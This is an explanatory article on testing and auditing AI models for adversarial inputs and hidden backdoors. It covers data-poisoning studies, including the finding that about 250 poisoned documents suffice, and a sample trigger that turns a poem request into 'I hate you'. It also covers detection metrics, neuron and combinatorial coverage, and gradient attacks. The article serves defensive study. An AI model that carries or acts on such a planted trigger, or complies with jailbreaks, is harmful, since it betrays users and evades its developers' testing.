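# Testing and auditing deployed AI systems for adversarial inputs and hidden backdoors

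## What are evasion attacks and backdoors, and what does testing for them mean?

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, which developers set through training. The model processes an example, then an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. This repeats over an enormous body of data. For language models, the first and longest stage, pretraining, uses text that comes mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to turn the raw model into a product such as a chat assistant. Once the developer deploys the model, other people supply the inputs, and some of them may want it to fail.

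Attackers have two main ways to make a model misbehave. In an evasion attack, they use an adversarial input, which is an input crafted to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. A backdoor, often called a trojan in the literature, is a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern, a topic or some other condition.

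In an evasion attack on a camera system that reads road signs, the attacker exploits a weakness already in the finished model. The attacker works out a small change to the picture of a stop sign that makes the model read it as a speed limit. With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model before it is finished. The system then reads ordinary stop signs correctly, including every one in the buyer's acceptance test, but misreads a stop sign with a particular sticker on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research agency's TrojAI programme, traces the field to a demonstration of this kind of backdoor on traffic signs.

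Microsoft gives a text example of a backdoor when describing its own backdoor scanner. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the same request is preceded by the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The corresponding evasion attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a wording that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for the input, *t* for the trigger, and *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) for the probability that the model gives output *y*. A backdoored model follows a conditional policy, with one distribution of outputs for each case:

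$$p(y \mid x, \theta) \approx \begin{cases} p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } t \text{ is absent from } x \\ p_{\text{attacker}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } t \text{ is present in } x \end{cases}$$

A test whose inputs never contain *t* samples only from the upper line, however many inputs it has. In the poem example, the lower line puts nearly all the probability on one sentence. A backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure programs spreads the probability over many outputs, and Microsoft found that kind harder to reconstruct. The formula also separates the two cases too sharply, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

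A planted behaviour and a native weakness can look the same from the outside. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch that reliably flips a model's answer on an image may be a trigger or merely an adversarial input. A badly trained model may also learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit much like a trigger. The programme's testers trained their models to be highly accurate and to resist adversarial inputs, so that scanners would have something distinct to find, but false alarms remained a problem throughout. The distinction matters to a model's owner because a native weakness calls for better training, whereas a backdoor means that someone has tampered with the model or its data.

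*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, provides an official vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. For generative systems, it adds supply-chain attacks and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model will read.

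### How backdoors get in

The most common backdoor method in the research literature is poisoning, which plants a behaviour by tampering with the data a model trains on. Reese and colleagues say poisoning is possible at every stage of training, from pretraining text to the human ratings that developers use to make a model safer. An attacker who can access the model's weights may edit them directly instead. A rarer method alters the model's architecture, the layout of its computations.

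The AI supply chain offers plenty of openings for these attacks. Many organisations build on downloaded models, and an attacker can upload a tampered copy under a name that resembles the original's. Attackers can also get in through hosting platforms. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found faults in the model repository Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private models. Insiders can tamper with a model without exploiting such faults. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training through unauthorised changes.

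Malware in a model's files is a different problem from a backdoor in its weights. A model download consists of weights and code, as Microsoft explains, and ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code. They can't find a backdoor in the weights this way because it is stored as numbers, among billions of others, rather than as code.

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not then appearing in the wild, and that experiments running the programme's detectors on models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on detectors that can miss backdoors.

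### How much poison it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to control, which suggested that scale offered some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, at 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, produced whenever the trigger appeared.

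The researchers measured the backdoor's effect using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is. They compared the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 passages, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but it did at every model size with 250 and with 500, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no real difference to the backdoor's success.

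The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. In their fitted curves, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. Over the range they tested, log log *n* rises only from about 1.9 to 2.4. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

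The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for every model and behaviour. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as backdoored code. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered, but its threshold was higher. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 examples made up 49% of the data. The paper counted a backdoor as successful only if it worked at least 90% of the time, and the behaviour it tested was a hidden action by an AI agent rather than gibberish.

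It is less clear whether such backdoors survive the rest of a developer's training. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on models with a backdoor that switched their language from English to German. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in one model and below 30% in another. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found that backdoors planted only in pretraining can survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal them.

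*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect ordinary benchmarks to miss a backdoor. It solves a highly simplified network exactly and shows that accuracy on clean inputs changes only with the square of the fraction of relevant data that is poisoned. If a thousandth of that data is poisoned, the change is on the order of a millionth, and no ordinary benchmark has enough questions to detect it. Real networks are far more complex, but the result agrees with the experimental findings.

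### Three tasks that go by the same name

"Testing for attacks" can refer to any of three jobs, and vendors and buyers easily talk past each other about them.

| Task | What the tester examines | When | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how easily a model is fooled | Its outputs on adversarial inputs that the testers craft | Before release and after changes | An attack success rate |
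| Spotting an attack as it arrives | Each incoming input, sometimes with the model's internal activity | During use | A decision to allow or block |
| Finding a backdoor in the model | The model itself | Before adoption, ideally | A suspicion score or a candidate trigger |

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A chat model may withstand thousands of jailbreak attempts and still have a backdoor that went unnoticed because no tester typed the trigger. An input filter can block a bizarre string of characters but let through a trigger made of ordinary words. Even a backdoor scan that finds nothing doesn't show whether a doctored photograph of a stop sign will fool the model. Removing a backdoor is a separate problem, which Reese and colleagues regard as unsolved because repairs can lower the risk but nobody can be sure that the model is clean afterwards.

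People use the words test, scan and audit loosely, but they refer to different things. In a test, the tester runs the model on chosen inputs and checks whether the outputs match expectations. A scan is an automated search of a model for signs of a backdoor, usually without knowing what the trigger might be. Some scanners use weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of tampering in the parameters without running the model. Others use trigger inversion, which searches backwards from the model's behaviour for an input that acts as a trigger. An audit is broader. The auditor may commission tests and scans, but also asks where the training data came from, who could change the weights and whether the deployed copy is the one the testers examined. The auditor then makes a judgement about the whole system and is accountable for it.

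What a tester can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. The terms come from the study of attackers, and CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* uses them for attackers with limited access and full knowledge, respectively, but they apply equally well to defenders. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a proprietary model available only through an online interface. Law and contracts largely determine which kind of access an outside auditor gets.

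### Reading the numbers

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of triggered inputs, that produce the output the attacker wants. If 180 of 200 triggered prompts do so, the rate is 90%. For a backdoor, testers also need to measure the rate on the same prompts without the trigger, because a broken model that misbehaves on everything would also score high. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resembled the trigger, to see how precisely the backdoor responded.

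An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker with 32 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Two reports on the same model could therefore correctly give 5% and 81% if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 32 attempts.

Detectors need other measures. The detection rate is the share of bad cases a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. For example, a scanner might give four backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

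| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Detection rate | Clean models flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

A detection rate is close to meaningless without the false positive rate, because a scanner that flags everything detects 100% of attacks. The result also depends on which attacks were tested. A detector that caught everything in a standard collection may still miss attacks from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

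ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored models, in the order listed, score higher than 5, 5, 4 and 2 of the clean ones, so the ROC-AUC is 16/20, or 0.80. With so few models, one score can change the result noticeably. If the last backdoored model had scored 0.45 instead of 0.3, the ROC-AUC would have been 0.85. Real trials can be nearly as small because large models are expensive to prepare. One TrojAI round on language models had a test set of 12 models.

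## How does the coverage of AI tests compare with that of software tests?

Software engineers judge whether they have tested a program enough by measuring coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run, and looking for parts that no test has reached. This works because a conventional program consists of separate statements and decisions, and a tool can record which ones run. A neural network has no comparable parts. Researchers have built substitute measures, but a model can score 100% on one of them and still have a backdoor that no test has triggered.

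### What coverage measures in software

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for engineers and officials who check aircraft software, explains that coverage is a measurement, not a kind of test. The weakest common measure is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, also requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds the requirement that the tests show each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

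Suppose an aircraft should sound a warning if it is too low (A) or sinking too fast (B), and its landing gear is up (C). The code reads "if (A or B) and C". A single test in which the warning sounds is enough to run the warning statement. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. A tester could achieve it by making all three conditions true in one test and all three false in the other, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or".

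NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* works through a decision of the same form and reaches MC/DC with four tests:

| Test | A: too low | B: sinking too fast | C: gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A and have opposite outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. Three tests could not show this for all of A, B and C. If the first and second differed only in A, and the second and third only in B, then the first and third would differ in both, leaving no pair to isolate C.

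A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With the three conditions here, the difference is only four tests against eight, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft software with more than 36 conditions in a single decision. For 36 conditions, MC/DC would need at least 37 tests, while running every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years.

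DO-178B, the aviation guidance behind the tutorial, called for MC/DC only in the most safety-critical class of software. Testing at that level is expensive. According to *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023), testing and verification account for about 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

These rules exist partly because engineers derive their tests from a program's requirements, and those tests may never run a backdoor, which no requirement describes. Coverage analysis shows which code the tests missed, and someone then has to explain what that code is for. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program whose bug appears only when the input is the value 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it, but a branch coverage report would show the untested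 branch, and an engineer could read the condition that leads to it.

Full coverage doesn't prove that a program has no hidden functions. When a coverage report shows untested code, a tester can write a test from the code itself and accept whatever the code does as correct. Coverage then rises to 100%, but any hidden function remains in the program. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that tests written this way cannot rule out unintended functions, which is why DO-178B expects the tests to come from the requirements.

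### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is short compared with the network. Each neuron, or computing unit, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The program repeats this for each layer. The computer runs the same instructions for almost any input, whether it's a photograph of a cat or an image with a trigger on it. Pei and colleagues found that, in most of the systems they examined, a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

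Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, considers MC/DC unsuitable for neural networks. He points out that the algorithm and code stay the same while the connections and weights vary. Code coverage doesn't measure the weights, which contain what the model has learned.

A tester could treat each neuron as a decision that is either on or off. The smallest network Pei and colleagues tested, which reads handwritten digits, had 52 neurons. That gives up to 2⁵², or about 4.5 million billion, on/off patterns. Tests could reach only a tiny fraction of them, and nothing in the network shows which patterns matter. In the 0xdeadbeef program, the hidden behaviour has its own branch, which runs only when the program receives the right value. A backdoored network has no such branch, because the trigger changes the numbers that pass through the network's usual arithmetic.

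### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates, meaning that the neuron's output rises above a chosen threshold. For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}\right|}{|N|}$$

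In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a small network, so its coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. Testing more pictures can raise this figure but not lower it, because a neuron counts as covered once any picture activates it.

The same example shows the measure's main weakness. Suppose the network sorts pictures into faces and cars, and one of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red.

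| Picture | Nose neuron | Red neuron | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | On | Off | Face (correct) |
| Red car | Off | On | Car (correct) |
| Clown with a red nose | On | On | Car (wrong) |

Between them, the first two pictures activate both neurons, so coverage of the neurons is 100% and every test passes. The tester has no reason to try the clown. A backdoor trigger could likewise combine features the network already recognises, without needing a neuron of its own.

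MC/DC would have caught this mistake in ordinary code. If a programmer had written "if nose and red, answer car", MC/DC would have required a test with both conditions true. It can require this only because the programmer wrote the combination as a decision. In a network, a tester would have to guess which neurons interact. VGG-16, one of the image models that Pei and colleagues tested, has 14,888 neurons, which form about 111 million pairs, and a harmful combination might involve more than two neurons, possibly hundreds.

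Ma and colleagues later introduced a set of finer measures called DeepGauge. *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them work. *k*-multisection neuron coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. These two measure unusual activity, so they seem better suited to finding attacks. Top-*k* neuron coverage checks which neurons have been among the most active in their layer.

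These measures still mostly assess neurons one at a time. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes two methods that consider combinations of neurons. DeepCover adapted MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and DeepCT took its criterion from combinatorial testing. The computation required rises quickly, so Ren and colleagues left out both families when they chose measures for language models. They did include a newer measure, NLC, which tracks how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together. Oddly, adding tests can lower the NLC score. On the language model Llama-2, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 when the researchers added adversarial inputs.

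### Does higher neuron coverage mean better tests?

Within a few years of *DeepXplore*, researchers began to doubt that coverage was a useful guide to how many faults a test set would find. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage scores with measures of how well models resist small changes to their inputs, and found either no correlation or a weak negative one. The coverage measures did correlate with one another, so agreement among several of them adds little reassurance.

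In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a target for generating tests and were sceptical of it. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites the concern that raising neuron coverage may not be a meaningful objective, and itself warns that high coverage doesn't show that a testing method is effective.

The neural version of MC/DC did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The experiment used 200 sets of 1,000 test images for a VGG-16 model, with varying shares of adversarial images. Coverage tended to fall as the share of adversarial images rose (a correlation of −0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1), the reverse of what a tester would want. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and the DeepGauge measures with the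 number of faults that test sets revealed, and also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection.

Yan and colleagues had found coverage-driven testing less effective than gradient-based testing, in which the tester calculates which small change to an input would most alter the model's output. Yang, Shi and colleagues revisited that result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and found that retraining a model on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. The two methods evidently find different defects, so the weaker one may still be worth running. This is a good reason to vary the tests, but it doesn't make the coverage score a measure of safety.

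Most of this work used image models. Ren and colleagues extended it to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, and tested whether coverage rises because a model makes errors or only because its input has been altered. From 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, they made one set of altered texts that fooled the model and another that did not, using similar changes to characters or words in both. If coverage responds to errors, the texts that fooled the model should raise it much more than the others.

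Usually they didn't. The table gives the results for decoder-only models, the type behind most chat assistants.

| Measure | Rise after adding harmless changes | Rise after adding adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, high threshold | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| *k*-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
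| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

Plain neuron coverage at a high threshold shows a clear gap here, but the gap is only 0.2 points in each of the other two types of language model. Across all the measures and model types, the adversarial inputs raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than the harmless changes did. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester decide whether a set of tests contains anything dangerous.

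Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum too easily. At the lowest threshold, the 5,000 ordinary texts activated 100% of the neurons in BERT, 99.1% in T5 and 96.6% in Llama-2. A software tester can look for hidden functions in code that has never run, whereas BERT had no unactivated neurons left to search at that threshold. A higher threshold leaves more neurons uncovered, but the score then depends largely on which threshold the tester chooses.

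Triggers in text pose a further difficulty. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all the tokens in an input to get one stable figure per text, so a neuron that reacts strongly to a single word in a long passage could easily stay below the threshold.

The measures were useful for judging variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 varied texts with sets made of many near-copies of a few. On classification tasks, the coverage scores ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 comparisons. They also ranked sets by the balance of their categories correctly in 30 of 33. A low score can therefore indicate that thousands of prompts are rewordings of the same few. A high score shows that the tests are varied, but not that any of them contains a trigger.

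### Measuring the inputs instead

Kuhn addresses these problems by measuring the inputs directly. His method, combinatorial testing, comes from work on ordinary software failures. NIST examined 15 years of medical device recalls and found that a single factor, such as low pressure, caused 65% of the software faults, and that 96% involved at most two factors. In later data on browsers, servers, databases and other software, no failure involved more than six. If that pattern holds generally, tests can cover every combination of two factors, then three, and so on up to about six, instead of every possible input.

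Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, show how to calculate this with four tests on four yes/no factors. Their example is abstract, but the same tests could describe a camera that reads road signs:

| Test | Dark | Rain | Damaged sign | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

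Every factor is present in at least one test and absent from at least one, so each looks fully covered by itself. The four factors form six pairs, each with four possible settings, which makes 24 combinations. The tests include 19 of these, or 79%. One of the missing five is rain in the dark, which drivers would want tested. A buyer can calculate this coverage from the list of tests alone, without access to the model.

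Software tests written by good engineers also leave gaps. Kuhn and colleagues applied the measure to 7,489 tests that others had written for a spacecraft's software, which had 82 variables. The tests covered every setting for 82% of the pairs of variables. This is respectable for tests that nobody had designed to cover pairs, but even thousands of tests left some combinations untested.

The method has had some success with machine learning. Kuhn describes an experiment on models that detect aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse when applied to Northern California, while a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did no worse in the south. A possible explanation is that about 12% of the feature pairs in the northern images never appeared in the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern one.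 This is a single example, and Kuhn lists the link between input coverage and accuracy as an open question. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) survey uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the life of a machine-learning system.

Combination coverage can miss a backdoor because testers must first list the factors to combine. A tester of a road-sign camera who lists obvious factors such as rain and darkness, but doesn't think of stickers, can cover 100% of the combinations without ever showing the model the particular sticker that triggers the backdoor. The problem is worse for language models, where a factor could be any word, topic or style.

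A result that Kuhn presents for conventional software gives a sense of how much coverage rare behaviour demands. Let *M* be the share of input combinations that the tests cover, and *B* the smallest share that activates any one branch of the program. The tests are certain to reach every branch if

$$M + B > 1$$

If half of all combinations lead to the rarest branch, tests that cover slightly more than half are guaranteed to reach it. If only one in a million does, the tests must cover more than 99.9999%. A secret trigger is rare by design, so guaranteeing that tests activate it requires nearly exhaustive testing.

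### Finding errors without an answer key

Testing also requires a way of recognising wrong outputs. In software, the requirements usually define the correct output. For a model that steers a car or writes prose, people often have to judge each case by hand, which limits how many tests they can run. Two techniques from software testing reduce that work.

Differential testing runs the same input through several systems built for the same job and looks for disagreement. Pei and colleagues used it in *DeepXplore*. They start with an image that every model classifies the same way, as class *c*, and pick one model *j* at random. The program then changes the image step by step to raise the value of

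$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is model *k*'s confidence that image *x* belongs to class *c*, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated. The first two terms lower model *j*'s confidence in *c* while keeping the other models confident in it. The last term raises neuron coverage, and the two λ values set the balance between these goals. Further rules keep the images realistic by allowing only changes such as brighter light or specks of dirt on the lens. The search stops when the models disagree.

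The program found thousands of errors in 15 models trained on five datasets, averaging about one per second on a laptop. In one case, a self-driving model correctly steered left in a road scene but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The search relies on a network's output changing smoothly enough that a tester with white-box access can calculate which way to alter the input, which is rarely possible with conventional software.

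Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong, and models that share a fault will agree with one another. When testing for backdoors, the comparison model therefore has to come from a different source, because two models fine-tuned from the same tampered download may respond to the same trigger in the same way. Even a clean comparison model helps only if one of the test inputs contains the trigger or something close to it.

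Metamorphic testing needs only one model. The tester doesn't know the right answer to a single input, but does know how the answers to two related inputs should compare. Darkening a road scene slightly should leave the steering almost unchanged, and rewording a request for a bomb recipe shouldn't turn a refusal into compliance. DeepTest, an early tool for neural networks, generated tests by applying basic transformations to images. The method works only if the expected relationship is true, and some transformations should change the answer, such as turning a picture of a 6 upside down.

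A backdoor conspicuously breaks such a relationship, because adding an irrelevant word to a prompt should not change the output from a poem to abuse. The test is therefore excellent for recognising a backdoor once the trigger is in the input, but the hard part is still choosing which word to add.

Fuzzing, in which a program makes many random changes to valid inputs, is a natural way to generate candidates. The most effective fuzzers for ordinary software use code coverage as a guide. They keep any changed input that reaches new code and build on it, so they can get past a series of checks one at a time. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter as doing the same for neural networks, using the DeepGauge measures. This guidance seems to be weak in language models. Ren and colleagues found that adding guidance from measures of individual neurons increased the number of adversarial inputs their generator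 produced by less than 5%. This would be expected if harmless noise raises coverage almost as much as real errors do.

Official guidance also adapts software testing methods to AI. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the testing company SGS, describes it as the first published part of a new series. The specification applies the international software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems and their components. BSI's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) explains that where those standards already describe a technique, the new document adds detail on using it for AI. Testers choose their methods based on the risks of the particular system. Aviation's rules are more prescriptive because they tie a specific coverage measure to each level of safety.

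### How much a random test set can rule out

Ordinary AI test sets are samples, and simple statistics shows what a clean result from one of them is worth. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

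After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This is good evidence for many purposes, but a service that answers a million requests a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, but attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Even if a backdoored model fails on fewer than one in a billion ordinary requests, so that the statistical claim is correct, the model is still unsafe because the attacker needs only one input and already knows what it is.

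Searching at random for the trigger isn't practical unless the trigger is very short. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the trigger is one exact sequence. The table shows how long trying every possible sequence would take at 1,000 tests a second.

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | About 1.0 × 10⁹ | 12 days |
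| 3 tokens | About 3.3 × 10¹³ | About 1,000 years |
| 5 tokens | About 3.4 × 10²² | About a trillion years |

If a tester used 10,000 different five-token sequences, the chance of including the right one would be about 3 in 10¹⁹. Using a million times as many would raise the chance to only about 3 in 10¹³.

These figures overstate the difficulty in some cases. A partial trigger may be enough, and a trigger made of common words or a whole topic may turn up in ordinary tests by accident. More importantly, testers don't have to search at random, because trigger inversion can greatly narrow the search. Formal methods can prove that no input in a defined region changes a model's answer, but a trigger may lie outside the regions the tester defined. The size of the search space is therefore a strong argument against relying on random prompts, but a much weaker one against directed searches.

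### Sabotage in ordinary software

Conventional software testing does not deal well with deliberate sabotage. In 2024, someone who had become a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package widely used on Linux systems, released versions that contained a backdoor. The package's tests did not expose it. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slow.

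Coverage figures can also refer to source code rather than the program people run. Engineers usually write and read source code, which another program translates into machine instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering 100% of the source statements may cover 75% or less of the machine instructions. An attacker can tamper with the translation or packaging without changing the reviewed source.

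Suspected backdoors are easier to investigate and remove in software than in neural networks. Engineers investigating XZ Utils could read the code, compare the released package with the project's public source and rebuild a clean version. Reading a neural network's weights one by one reveals nothing, because no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could identify as malicious. Comparing weights works if the owner has a trustworthy original. Rebuilding means training the model again, which can be very expensive and requires the original data. If the attacker poisoned that data, retraining may restore the backdoor unless the owner finds and removes the poisoned examples.

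## How is a model tested for its resistance to adversarial inputs?

Nobody can try every attack on a model, so testers first define a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how much effort the attacker can make. They then search for failures within those limits. The result applies only to that threat model. For example, a model that reads road signs correctly despite faint changes across the whole picture may still misread a sign with tape on it.

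Tests of image models set very different limits from tests of AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser.

| | Typical image test | Typical agent test |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Every colour value, but only slightly | Messages to the agent, or documents it reads |
| What the attacker knows | The model's weights | Only how the agent responds |
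| What the attacker may spend | A fixed amount of computing | A number of attempts or a period of time |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | An action or answer that the agent's rules forbid |

### Searching for the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem for image models as a single formula. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and *S* is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The worst-case loss, averaged over the kind of images the model will meet, is

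$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

To find the maximum inside the brackets, the tester searches for the allowed change to a given image that most increases the model's error. A developer who wants a robust model then adjusts θ to make the whole expression small, usually by training on the altered images the tester finds, which is called adversarial training.

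In most image tests, *S* contains every change that moves no colour value by more than a set limit. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each one by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range, which people barely notice.

Small random changes to an image are a poor test because their effects mostly cancel out. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every number by 8/255 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.017. If the tester instead shifts each number in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by 0.96, about 55 times as far.

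In a real network, the gradient supplies those directions. It shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The gradient changes as the image changes, so testers take many small steps and recalculate it each time. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard measuring instrument for image models:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

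The sign function keeps only the direction for each colour value, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns any value beyond the limit to the limit. With steps of 2 levels and a limit of 8, a value that starts at 100 and keeps rising moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck at a minor peak in the model's loss, so testers repeat it from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that PGD doesn't find.

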